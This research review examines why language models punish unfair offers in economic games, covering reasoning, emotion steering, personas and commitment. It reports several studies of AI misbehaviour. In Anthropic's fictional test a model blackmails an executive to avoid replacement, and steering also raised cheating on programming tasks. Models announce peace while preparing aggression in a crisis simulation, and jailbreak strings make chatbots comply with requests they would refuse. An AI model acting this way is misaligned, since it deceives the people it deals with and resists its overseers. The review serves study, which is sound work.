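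The second explanation fits the language that some reasoning models use. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 still used terms such as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning. Because o3 had no loss to discover by reasoning, a habit of bargaining explains this language better than a calculation does. But the paper warns that a model's written reasoning may rationalize a choice that has other causes.

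Li and Shirado suggest that such a habit might arise because human feedback rewards models for being generous, while reasoning techniques partly descend from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The poker explanation is speculative, since reward training on mathematics and code involves no opponent.

A habit learned in training should also appear when a reasoning model answers without reasoning first. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B have a thinking mode, but in Bin Tareaf's public goods game they answered without extended reasoning and never spent points to punish anyone. This fits a habit of saving points, but Qwen3 8B also accepted every ultimatum offer when refusing would have earned it more, so it may just be passive.

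Sensitivity to payoffs may also begin before reward training. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu and colleagues compared public goods games with different returns on contributing. Contributions were lower at the worst returns than at the best by about 3 percentage points in base models, 10 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after later training. Most of the increase in sensitivity therefore came before any training on rewards or preferences.

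On balance, the results suggest that training, rather than reasoning itself, makes some models much less cooperative than others, because turning reasoning on within the same commercial model has usually changed little. It is less clear whether training also explains differences in costly punishment, since R1 punishes readily despite its reward training, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet punishes more as a bystander when it reasons.

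### Changing only the reasoning

To separate the explanations, researchers could vary how long the same model reasons in a third-party punishment game. Asking for a certain length isn't enough, since *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some", instead cut the reasoning off at fixed lengths and grouped uncut answers by their actual length. If the tendency to punish is shallow, the model should punish often when it answers at once and less often as it reasons for longer. Punishment should be rare even in immediate answers if reward training has installed a habit of not punishing.

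A second experiment would compare versions of one model from before and after reward training, each with and without reasoning. Suppose the earlier version punishes 90 times in 100 without reasoning. If the tendency to punish is shallow, this version should punish much less when it reasons, perhaps 50 times, and reward training should change little. If reward training instead created a habit of punishing less, the earlier version should punish about 90 times and the later one about 50, whether or not they reason.

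Researchers should also vary how many points a punisher gives up. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a bystander who punishes loses between 0 and 9 points, chosen at random. A model that holds back only to keep its points should punish again when it would lose none.

Finally, researchers could change what the reasoning contains. *Entertain, then Cancel* inserted a fixed sentence at the start of a model's reasoning or just before its end. In a punishment game, that sentence could state the price of punishing in one version and describe the harm to the victim in another. If the sentence about price alone reduced punishment as much as several hundred tokens of the model's own reasoning, the rest of the reasoning would add little to the effect.

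## Do emotion-like states inside models drive punishment?

People often turn down a stingy offer, or pay to punish a cheat, partly out of anger. Psychologists test this by changing people's emotions while keeping the offer the same. *Sparks of Rationality* cites a 2007 experiment by Harlé and Sanfey in which sad responders rejected more unfair offers than happy or neutral ones, even though the proposer hadn't caused their sadness. In 2010, Moretti and di Pellegrino found that disgust also raised rejections. A 1998 study found that angry people blamed wrongdoers more and wanted harsher punishments.

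A model could punish unfair splits as people do without any internal state that works like anger, if it links the two because they occur together in text. Or an unfair split might activate an internal state that insults and broken promises also activate, and this state might make punishment more likely.

Suppose a model punishes 10 percent of fair splits and 60 percent of unfair ones. Researchers then show it an unfair split while holding its emotion-like state at the level it has for a fair one. If unfairness affects punishment only directly, the model still punishes 60 percent of the time. If the state accounts for the whole difference, the rate falls to 10 percent. A rate of 30 percent would mean that the state accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points.

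### Mood ratings in a punishment game

*Outraged AI* compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people in a game where a bystander can punish. Two players earned 30 points together, and one of them, the divider, kept between 15 and 20. The bystander had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Before and after deciding, bystanders rated how pleasant and how intense their emotion was, each on a scale from −100 to 100.

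The agents came from only four models, each run 1,017 times. The prompt for each run listed the age, gender and personality scores of a different human participant, including a score for how strongly that person reacts to injustice.

All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models' punishment rates jumped between 15–15 and 16–14 and then stayed about level up to 20–10. The cost of punishing also affected the models' decisions less than people's, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

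If anger drove these choices, the models should punish a 20–10 split more than a 16–14 split, unless the slightest inequality already made them as angry as they could get. A rule such as "punish any unequal split" explains the jump more simply, and the researchers describe the models as following something like it.

The case that emotion drives punishment rests on the models' mood ratings. After unfair splits, all four models reported more unpleasant emotions than people did, and the more unpleasant the rating, the more likely the models were to punish. Three of the four also reported feeling better after punishing than after leaving the divider unpunished. A second study left out the mood questions, and punishment fell.

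The table's first column gives the correlation between mood and punishment after unfair splits. A negative number means a worse mood went with more punishment. The second column gives the factor by which the mood questions multiplied the odds of punishing, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients. A factor of 2 would raise a punishment rate of 50 percent to 67 percent, and a factor of 5.5 would raise it to 85 percent.

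| Player | Correlation of mood with punishment | Effect of mood questions on the odds of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | × 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | × 169 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | × 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | × 5.5 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | × 2.1 |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders. The questions had by far the most effect on GPT-3.5, whose mood hardly predicted punishment and which reported unpleasant emotions even after fair splits. If the questions worked by strengthening a mood that drives punishment, they should instead have had the most effect on the models whose mood best predicts punishment. This comparison is rough, since it covers four models and odds can change enormously when a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent.

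### Does a report reveal a state or create one?

The models may have merely inherited the link between emotion and punishment from their training text. *Outraged AI* says the effect of the mood questions rules this out, but it doesn't, because the rating becomes part of the text that the model continues. In the earlier example of 100 characters, one indignant line raised the predicted rejection rate from 40 to 87 percent. A rating of −80 could have the same effect, since characters who have just called themselves furious tend to act furious.

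The researchers checked whether any extra question would have the same effect by having 66 people solve simple sums and mark the answers on the same kind of grid. This didn't change how often they punished, but the researchers ran this check only on people.

Models may need the check more. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared models' ratings of their own states with measurements taken inside the models. As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for happy text and for sad text, then subtract the sad average from the happy one. The result is a direction, and the position of a new activation along it gives a happiness score. Steering means adding the direction to the activations, which pushes the model's output towards happiness. For example, if activations average (3, 1) in happy text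 and (1, 1) in sad text, the direction is (2, 0). Steering at half strength adds (1, 0), so an activation of (1, 4) becomes (2, 4).

Martorell and Bianchi used internal scores to measure how happy, interested, focused and impulsive eight models were over 100 conversations each. After each answer, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. Even where the ratings reliably rose with the internal score, the score before the question explained only 2 percent of the variation in ratings, while the score just after it explained almost 14 percent.

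Asking the question moved the internal score by about three standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the previous answer. Steering changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so these directions do affect the ratings. But in 23 of the 32, the rating was more closely related to one of the other three states than to the one it was supposed to describe.

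Martorell and Bianchi didn't measure anger. If anger behaves like the states they did measure, a mood rating in a punishment game mostly describes the model's state after it is asked about its mood, and asking an unrelated question might also change how much the model punishes.

Models can also fail to report a state that affects what they write. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered models towards pain, sadness and fear and asked them what they felt. In the main runs at one steering strength, models named pain in only 5 of 1,800 reports. They named sadness and fear somewhat more often. An unsteered model could recognize the emotion in the steered models' answers even when they didn't report it. A model that reports no anger might therefore still punish because of an anger-like state.

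Researchers could test whether the written rating or the internal state drives the decision by replacing the model's own mood rating with an invented number before it decides whether to punish. If a model that wrote −80 punishes much less when the prompt shows +40 instead, the written number matters more than whatever produced it.

### Inducing sadness and disgust

Inducing an emotion avoids relying on the model's own report. *Sparks of Rationality* used two methods. One was a prompt that told the model to pretend to feel an emotion and gave examples. The other was to steer the model's activations along directions derived from text that people had labeled by emotion.

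Prompting and steering produced very different reasoning. When the prompt asked for fear, a Qwen3 model wrote that the user wanted it to act frightened, then reasoned about what a frightened person would choose. When the researchers steered it towards fear instead, its reasoning contained frightened phrases such as "I'm shaking". In tests with gambles, prompted fear made the model refuse nearly every gamble. Steering made it more cautious, but its choices still depended on how much it could win.

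In the ultimatum game, induced sadness and disgust made most models reject more unfair offers. The main exception was the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B. The researchers caution that training data may describe this well-known effect. This matters most when a prompt induces the emotion, because the model could recall what sad responders do. It is less of a problem with steering because the prompt never names the emotion, although a steered model may write sad words and then continue as a sad responder would.

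However, models don't always reproduce even the best-known findings in behavioral economics. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it, but the models asked for less than they would pay.

The ultimatum test covered sadness and disgust but not anger, the emotion most obviously connected to revenge. The researchers did induce anger in a test about legal cases, such as one about a salesman who hides a defect in a used car. With reasoning turned on, steering towards anger tended to make models assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment. With reasoning off, this effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. In a separate set of gambling tests, steering only the reasoning had broadly similar effects to steering both the reasoning and the final answer. An induced emotion may therefore influence a choice largely through the reasoning a model writes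 before it answers.

A direction labeled "anger" may contain more than the anger that leads to punishment. Anger reduces support for welfare payments in people, but it increased support in many of the models. The researchers suggest that their direction may mix anger at a person with moral outrage or compassion.

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to make the games harder to recognize. They set seven kinds of game in new situations and removed emotional words from the options. The 2,314 ultimatum scenarios were based on matches of the strategy game Diplomacy or on people's jobs. The researchers then steered small models with directions based on people's descriptions of events that had made them angry, joyful, afraid, disgusted, sad or surprised.

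The emotions shifted the models' choices, but often not in the way they shift people's. Some models barely responded, and others moved the opposite way. We would expect this if part of the human-like pattern depends on recognizing a famous experiment. But Lin and colleagues also used different models and directions from those in *Sparks of Rationality*, so the disguise may not explain the difference.

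### Anger inside Claude

The most detailed evidence on anger comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and extracted a direction for each emotion.

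To check that the directions capture more than emotional vocabulary, the researchers varied only the dose in a prompt where a user mentioned taking Tylenol. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active.

The "angry" direction became active when a user asked Claude for help getting young, low-income customers with high spending to use a product more. Its activity stayed high throughout Claude's reasoning as Claude recognized that the request was harmful. If this was anything like anger, it was similar to a bystander's anger in third-party punishment, because nobody had wronged Claude.

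Anthropic also steered the model towards anger in a fictional test where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. An early version of the model did so 22 percent of the time without steering. Moderate anger raised the rate. With strong anger, the model instead revealed the executive's affair to the whole company, which hurt him but destroyed its own leverage. (Steering towards desperation also increased blackmail, as well as cheating on programming tasks, while steering towards calm reduced both.)

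Exposing the affair resembles costly punishment, because the model gave up its best chance of achieving its goal and harmed its target anyway. It might also be a side effect of steering too strongly, which can make a model less coherent. An ultimatum game with a wide range of offers would be a better test. A model steered towards anger should reject more unfair offers but still accept fair ones, whereas a model that had merely become less coherent might reject both.

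According to Anthropic, these directions mostly represent the emotion relevant to what the model is reading or about to write, rather than a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story about a furious character, the "angry" direction may track that character's anger and then go back to tracking Claude's own part in the conversation. Such a model could hold a grudge for 30 rounds without staying angry throughout, because it could reconstruct the anger each round from the record of what the other player did. That would fit a result from Liu and colleagues in *The Memory Curse*: replacing most of the record with cooperative rounds restored much of the cooperation.

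### What comes from pretraining

Anthropic attributes these directions to learning to predict text, since representing a writer's emotions helps a model predict what they write. Radford's network learned to track whether reviewers liked a product for the same reason. Where post-training doesn't specify how the assistant should behave, the model may fall back on human emotional patterns.

Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. The company doesn't conclude that Claude feels anything.

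Anthropic found that the directions come from pretraining and that post-training changes how active they are. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training increased activity for emotions such as "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and reduced it for intense ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Exasperation is close to anger, so post-training may have made angry responses rarer too, but the company's summary has no figure for anger.

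*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) notes that Anthropic also changed its base model's preferences by steering it with emotion directions, so these directions could affect choices before any post-training. In other models, researchers have mostly compared how the directions are arranged. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that the main axis, from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, exists before post-training.

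Post-training affects this arrangement differently in different models. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that instruction tuning made different emotions easier to tell apart inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising a measure of separation from 0.044 to 0.091. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, tuning lowered the same measure from 0.089 to 0.038.

These comparisons support the idea that models inherit representations of emotion from text, but they don't show that the inherited representation of anger causes punishment. To test this, researchers would need to steer a base model and its post-trained version towards anger and have both play the same punishment game. If anger raised punishment equally in both, post-training would have left anger's effect on punishment unchanged. If anger raised punishment only in the base model, post-training would have removed that effect without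 removing the representation.

### Anger, or a situation that makes people angry?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that Anthropic's method can't distinguish an emotion from the situations that usually go with it. In most stories about an angry character, someone has wronged that character. A direction extracted from such stories might represent "I am angry" or "someone has been wronged". Steering with either kind of direction could make punishment more likely, and either would be active when a model reads about an unfair split.

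If the direction represents the situation, steering changes the model's interpretation of what happened. It might punish a fair proposer because it treats the proposer as a cheat. Researchers could test this with stories in which a character's emotion doesn't match his situation, such as a man who stays calm after being robbed or one who wakes up furious for no reason. They could also ask a steered model to describe the offer it received. If it correctly calls the offer fair but still rejects it, a mistaken belief about the situation would be a weaker explanation for the rejection.

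*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Anthropic's findings with how emotions work in animals and people, where they redirect attention, change the speed of decisions and alter motivation. The paper argues that Claude's representations affect its output without reorganizing its processing in this way. It adds that human emotions don't have uniform signatures in the brain, so the consistent directions in Claude are not obviously a sign of similarity. For predicting punishment, though, it may be enough that the state reliably changes what the model does.

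### Forgiving words and unforgiving choices

If anger makes a model punish, a push towards forgiveness might make it stop. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tried this with Qwen 2.5-7B. They had the model answer each of a set of questions about moral dilemmas under ten instructions, five encouraging second chances and letting go of grudges, and five encouraging accountability and caution. GPT-4.1-mini rated how forgiving each answer was from 0 to 100, and they kept only the pairs where the answer to the forgiving instruction scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

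For each pair *i*, they averaged the model's activations over the forgiving answer (*P*ᵢ) and over the unforgiving one (*N*ᵢ). The forgiveness direction *x* is the average difference across all *n* pairs:

*x* = (1/*n*) · Σ(*P*ᵢ − *N*ᵢ)

They added *βx* to the model's activations at layer 20 of 28 while it played a game. A positive *β* should make the model more forgiving and a negative *β* less so. They kept *β* between −3 and 3 because the model became incoherent outside that range.

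One of their games allowed costly punishment. The model and another player had each received $25 from a shared pool, and the other player had then taken an extra $15. The model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15. In other games, it decided how much money to entrust to someone who had kept everything last time, or which of two partners to choose.

When the model was steered with a positive *β*, GPT-4.1-mini rated its answers as more forgiving in every game. But its choices became less forgiving in the trust games, the punishment game and the partner-choice game. In the trust games, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence through small steps and sent around $30. Without steering, it more often sympathized with the other player's difficulties and focused on what it could gain by investing.

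Steering can change this model's decisions as well as its words. When Sun and Zhang built a direction for altruism in the same way, raising *β* from 0 to 3 increased the model's average gift in a dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. But steering could change words more than decisions. In a game about compensating someone the model had harmed, strong steering tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by only 50%.

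The instructions behind the forgiveness direction may explain part of the gap. The unforgiving ones told the model to set boundaries, remember past harm and be careful about restoring trust, but never to get even. The direction therefore runs from caution to reconciliation, and a vengeful player might not lie at either end. The examples were also written answers to dilemmas, so the model learned nothing from them about paying or withholding money. A direction that captures how people *talk* about forgiveness could easily leave the decision to punish unchanged or push it the wrong way.

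GPT-4.1-mini also selected the examples as well as judging the results, so the ratings may partly reflect what that model classifies as forgiving. Sun and Zhang tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and the gap may be smaller in larger models. To look for what makes a model hold back from punishing, researchers could build a second direction from decisions, comparing activations when a model pays the $5 to punish with activations when it keeps the money. If steering with that direction changed punishment in games with quite different stories, the direction would be a better candidate than forgiving language for the source of the restraint.

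## Are these tendencies commitments or roles?

A committed player carries out a threat even when doing so no longer benefits it, so others who foresee this must take the threat into account. A role lasts only while the context supports it, and a new prompt or a well-chosen message might end it. Either kind of player could reject the same low offer, but a proposer has a reason to offer more only if he expects the responder to still refuse when he makes a low offer.

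### How often a model has to refuse

Suppose a proposer with 100 units is deciding whether to keep 50 or 80, and the responder always accepts an even split. If she rejects the greedy offer with probability *q*, that offer earns him 80(1 − *q*) on average. It beats the even split when

80(1 − *q*) > 50
*q* < 0.375

A proposer can split 100 units evenly with a model or make a greedy offer that keeps 80 for himself. If the model rejects the greedy offer 60 percent of the time, that offer earns him 32 units on average, so he does better by splitting evenly. If he can reword the model's instructions and cut the rejection rate to 10 percent, the greedy offer earns him 72 on average, and the model's tendency to reject it no longer deters him. He then earns 22 units more than he would from an even split, which gives him a good reason to try rewording the instructions.

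For a proposer who wants to keep *k* units, the limit is 1 − 50/*k*, which is 17 percent for 60 units, 44 percent for 90, and never more than one half. A proposer therefore has reason to take a responder seriously even if the responder doesn't refuse every time.

A responder gains from rejecting greedy offers only if enough proposers know that she does. Suppose a model rejects 60 percent of greedy offers, and a share *w* of proposers know this and split evenly. The others offer 20. The model earns 50 from each informed proposer and an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 from each of the others, which averages 8 + 42*w* per proposer. A model that accepts everything would earn 20 from each proposer. Rejecting greedy offers therefore earns more only when *w* is above 12/42, or about 29 percent.

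### Role-play or a stable character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to a performer in improvisational theatre. The language model starts with many characters that fit the conversation so far, unlike an actor in a scripted play, who has studied one in advance. Each new line rules some of the model's characters out. The paper, which is mainly about base models, concludes that a chatbot has no true voice behind its characters.

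Its best illustration is the game of 20 questions. If a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, the chatbot gives answers that are consistent with one another and at the end names an object that fits them all, without having settled on one at the start. If the person regenerates the last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object.

A bargaining model might likewise have no fixed limit, only a probability of refusing each offer. If the proposer can resend a rejected offer to a fresh copy of the model, a model that rejects the greedy offer 60 percent of the time will reject it twice in a row only 36 percent of the time. That is below the 37.5 percent threshold, so a single retry makes the greedy offer worthwhile. Retrying doesn't help against a model that always refuses anything under 40.

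Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chatbot playing 20 questions could easily commit to an object by recording it in notes that the user can't see. A bargaining model could do the same with its lowest acceptable offer. As long as every later answer draws on that note, the limit holds for the rest of the negotiation, whatever character the model is playing.

If the prompt selects the character, changing the prompt should change how the model plays. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested this on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. They gave it characters such as a community organizer, a selfless philanthropist and a ruthless equities trader, using descriptions that didn't mention the payoffs. The model's choices partly fit these descriptions, more clearly in a one-shot dictator game than in a six-round prisoner's dilemma.

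Marks and colleagues agree that a chatbot plays a character, but argue that post-training makes one character, the assistant, a stable default. On their account, we can use that character's traits to predict what the system will do in a new situation, much as we would with a person. A vengeful assistant would then be vengeful in most conversations, and its opponents would have to plan for that.

Some of their evidence suggests that the assistant's preferences also affect text outside its own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, a kind of task the model tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Its base model showed no such bias. If the preference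 belonged only to a character who speaks in the assistant's turn, it shouldn't affect the coin result in the user's message.

The same paper has other evidence of how much the character depends on its setting. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats in a prompt that lacked the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a code file. Marks and colleagues also describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to being an assistant. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the assistant end of that direction, and it then behaved less like an assistant. A negotiation that turns into a quarrel might have the same effect, at the point when the opponent most needs to predict what the model will do.

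So the two accounts disagree more about how consistently the model keeps to a role than about whether it plays one. A character that appeared in every negotiation and never gave way would in practice be a committed type.

### Five changes to the game

Researchers can test how firm a tendency is by changing the game and checking whether the model still punishes. They also need to allow for a player that punishes only when doing so brings a later benefit.

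| Change | Committed type | Character set by context | Calculating player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing costs more | Keeps punishing | Does what the character would do | Stops when it no longer pays |
| Everyone knows it is the last round | Keeps punishing | Does what the character would do | Stops |
| Nobody will find out who punished | Keeps punishing | Does what the character would do | Stops if it punished for its reputation |
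| The prompt describes someone else | Keeps punishing | Changes with the character | Follows the payoffs as before |
| The opponent argues against punishing | Keeps punishing | May change | Changes only if the argument affects the payoffs |

A model playing a furious character might punish however much it has to give up, even in the last round and in secret, and still stop as soon as someone gives it a calmer character. Tests that make the model give up more to punish, announce the last round and hide who punished can therefore rule out calculated self-interest, but they can't show on their own that the model is committed to punishing.

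The models in *Outraged AI* looked more committed to punishing than people did, because the cost of punishing affected their decisions less. But they may only have been following a simple rule, which a new prompt could replace.

Tests in which models know which round is last have given mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's games, while Claude Opus 4.6 carried on much as before. In *COOPSHIFT*, the record of past play still lowered contributions when no further rounds could follow. These results concern cooperation. A similar test of punishment would let a model give up some of its own payoff to harm a cheat after the final move, when doing so could not affect later play.

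### Punishing in private

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* compared punishment with and without a reputational benefit. An agent running on GPT-4o saw a player with $10 give nothing to a partner, and could then pay $2 to take $6 from that player. The agent was told that its next partner would learn what it had done in the public version, and that nobody would find out in the private version.

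In 400 runs, 64.8 percent of agents punished in public and 48.9 percent in private, so the private rate was about three quarters of the public rate. The paper attributes the punishment that remained in private to an intrinsic moral motive.

The agents' roles may have supplied that motive. Each agent had a background and personality, and before deciding, it was prompted to describe its approach to trust and fairness as opposed to maximizing its own payoff. An agent that has just described itself as fair-minded is likely to keep playing a fair-minded character, in public or in private. In the public version without these personas, every agent punished, so GPT-4o punished more reliably as its default character than when it was given others. Running the private version without personas would show whether the default character also punishes when nobody is watching.

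The same experiment shows how a disposition to punish can later benefit the agent that has it. After deciding whether to punish, each agent became the recipient in a trust game. Its new partner sent an average of 50 percent of the available money if the agent had punished and 41 percent if it had not. The extra trust was justified, because punishers returned 55 percent of what they received and non-punishers returned 45 percent.

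But partners sent more to punishers only when a prompt had them consider what kind of person they were dealing with. Otherwise, they sent about 48 percent to punishers and non-punishers alike. A threat or a reputation has no effect if the other side doesn't think about it, and current AI agents may not unless someone has set them up to.

### Changing the character

The largest test of changed roles is *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 400,000 ultimatum decisions from 17 freely downloadable models. The prompts described five personalities, based on a psychological measure of how far people pursue their own interests at others' expense. The least selfish personality puts fairness first and "rarely" harms others, while the most selfish is ruthless and willing to harm others for personal gain.

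Proposers had €40 and could offer half or €8. All responders received the €8 offer. These are the same proportions as in the example above, so a proposer does better with the greedy offer unless responders reject it more than 37.5 percent of the time.

| Character in the prompt | Proposers offering half | Responders rejecting €8 |
|---|---|---|
| Least selfish | 91% | 31% |
| Middle | 42% | 8% |
| Most selfish | 17% | 25% |

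A short character description was enough to turn mostly fair proposers into mostly greedy ones. Responders changed less, and in no consistent direction. The fairest characters rejected offers most often and the balanced ones least. The most selfish description could push a responder either way, because a ruthless character might take the money or enjoy making the other player lose it.

None of these averages reaches 37.5 percent. Across all personalities, models rejected about 20 percent of the €8 offers, so on the 100-unit scale a greedy proposer would earn an average of 64 instead of 50. The human responders used for comparison rejected 19 percent, which wouldn't deter a greedy proposer either. Yet 81 percent of the human proposers offered half. They may have overestimated the risk of rejection or simply wanted to be fair.

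Averages over 17 models hide some whose rejections would deter greedy offers. An uncensored version of Llama 2 rejected about 80 percent of the offers, while five models accepted every offer under every personality. Six models rejected more than half of the offers under at least one personality. Qwen 2.5 first did so when the prompt described a fairly selfish character, so a proposer would need to know its prompt to predict how it would respond.

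The five models that always accepted are a reminder that surviving a change of role doesn't make a tendency a useful commitment. Their behavior was perfectly stable, and it invited every proposer to be greedy. (Ferraz and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether more selfish people reject such offers more or less often, so their study can't settle whether the models respond to these characters as people would.)

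In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) gave seven models characters with one of nine levels of agreeableness or openness, from "extremely low" to "extremely high", and had them respond to offers out of $10. More agreeable characters generally accepted more offers. More open characters accepted fewer in every model, although in people openness is associated with accepting unfair offers. Only GPT-4's responses changed steadily in one direction as the level rose. In the other models, a stronger description sometimes had less effect than a weaker one.

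An owner who wants to use a role as a threat may add "very" to a description of a tough negotiator and get a softer negotiator. An opponent trying to weaken the model faces the same problem, at least until he has tested enough wordings to find one that works.

### Preferences that depend on the framing

Economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford have asked whether models have something more stable than a role. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in a dictator game, where the other player can't punish, and fitted a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the results.

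In that formula, giving away one more unit shrinks the giver's lead by two. The giver loses 1 and gains 2*g*, where *g* is the weight on being ahead, so an even split is best whenever *g* is above one half. The fitted weight was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models with estimates, and about 0.17 for the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the weight stays below 1, because a player with a higher weight would throw money away just to reduce a lead.

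Cook and colleagues call these preferences consistent, partly because the share that models offered didn't depend on the size of the sum. But the share depended heavily on the role the prompt gave the model. Mistral Small 3.1 advised a player to give away about 1 percent, but it gave about 44 percent when told to take that player's role and about 16 percent when addressed directly as a participant. No single weight on being ahead of the other player could explain all three offers.

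Describing the same payoffs as a currency trade also moved most models towards keeping everything, and both Llama 4 models then gave nothing. The models' written reasoning suggests that this was partly because the new story led them to rely less on what they knew about famous economic games. But even a person with firm principles might give less to an institutional buyer than to a stranger in a game, so changing the story isn't always a fair test of commitment.

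Personas had much less effect on most models. The researchers gave seven models 60 invented characters, such as a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas, Georgia. Differences between the characters explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but at most 6 percent in each of the other six models. One model playing an accountant still offered 45 percent but justified the offer in an accountant's language.

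These characters had jobs, ages and home towns, while the ones Ferraz and colleagues used came with instructions about how selfish to be. That may be why the biographical characters changed the models' behavior so much less. A model's default fairness seems able to persist when the model is given a new biography, but often not when it is given new motives or a new description of the task. The dictator game has no punishment, so we can't assume that a model's tendency to refuse unfair offers would be equally hard or easy to change.

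### An opponent who argues back

An opponent usually can't edit the instructions that a company gives its model, but his messages become part of the same text that the model continues. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a long conversation can extend or overwrite the character described in the opening prompt. Users have led chatbots, sometimes unintentionally, to play roles that their designers never intended.

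An opponent might turn a model's refusal into an acceptance without any argument, by including a string of near-nonsense in the offer. Marks and colleagues discuss strings of this kind, found by automated search on freely available models, that make chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. They think such strings work by corrupting the model's portrayal of the assistant rather than by persuading it.

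Neither example involves bargaining, so we still need a direct test. Researchers could send every responder the same offer of 20 out of 100 with one of five messages:

- no message
- an unrelated message of the same length
- a claim that the proposer can't afford to give more
- a reminder that refusing will earn the responder nothing
- an instruction to play a patient adviser who accepts any profit

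A fair-minded person might reasonably accept a low offer from a proposer who can't afford more. The reminder gives the responder no new information, so a committed type would ignore it. Some models punish less when they reason first, and they might also punish less when an opponent supplies the reasoning. If the instruction to play a patient adviser cuts the rejection rate below 37.5 percent, the proposer can remove the threat by adding one sentence.

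### Do models carry out their own threats?

A model's threat can also fail because it was a bluff, or because the model's later output doesn't match what it announced. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied whether models' actions matched their words in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models announced an intended action and separately chose an actual one, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

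The models sometimes announced peaceful intentions while preparing aggressive actions, so an opponent couldn't trust their announcements. But a model that breaks its promises of restraint may still carry out its threats. Researchers would have to count threats separately from promises, and check whether the model carries out more than 37.5 percent of them, to find out whether they would deter the greedy proposer in the earlier example.

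The games also show that a believable threat may not produce a concession. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides were highly credible. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the violence. The deterrence calculation assumes a proposer who compares 32 with 50 and chooses 50, but if the opponent won't back down, a committed type only ensures that both lose.

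The results were very different when games had a deadline. Claude won all its games against the other models without a deadline and a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three quarters. When the two played each other, Claude won all three games without a deadline and GPT-5.2 won all three with one. The scenarios also differed in other ways, and there were few games. Still, anyone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it behaves when there is one.

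An ultimatum game would test this more cleanly. One group of responders would announce that they will refuse anything below 40, and a second group would announce nothing. Both would then be offered 39. Researchers could also delete the announcement from the context of some responders in the first group before the offer arrives. If only the responders that can still see their announcement refuse, the commitment depends on the written record. Such a commitment might be good enough in practice if nobody can remove the record.

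### When a role can do the work of a commitment

The proposer in the example cares about the probability of rejection, not whether the model is angry, has a lasting preference or is playing a role. A role can therefore deter him as well as a real temper would, if he can predict the model's response and can't change it.

A model's choices are often predictable. Ferraz and colleagues found that changing the randomness setting moved the average model's choices by less than 5 percentage points, so the same prompt usually produced similar behavior. An opponent with access to the same model and instructions could run the negotiation a few hundred times in advance.

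If he knows the model but not its instructions, he has to guess how often it will reject greedy offers. Suppose he gives probability *r* to the prompt that makes it reject 60 percent of them, and 1 − *r* to one that makes it reject 10 percent. He then expects a rejection rate of 0.1 + 0.5*r*, which is above 37.5 percent only if *r* is above 0.55. An owner could publish the prompt to convince him, but this would also help him search for a message that defeats it.

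The owner also has to give up some control. Once an offer of 20 has arrived, the owner would rather have 20 than nothing, and could run the model again with a more forgiving prompt. A proposer who expects this will offer 20. A calm responder's threat to reject a low offer lacks credibility for the same reason. People can't easily change their temper when a bad offer arrives, which is part of what made anger useful in Frank's account. But a model's owner can change its prompt in seconds, unless a contract or software makes the model's first answer final.

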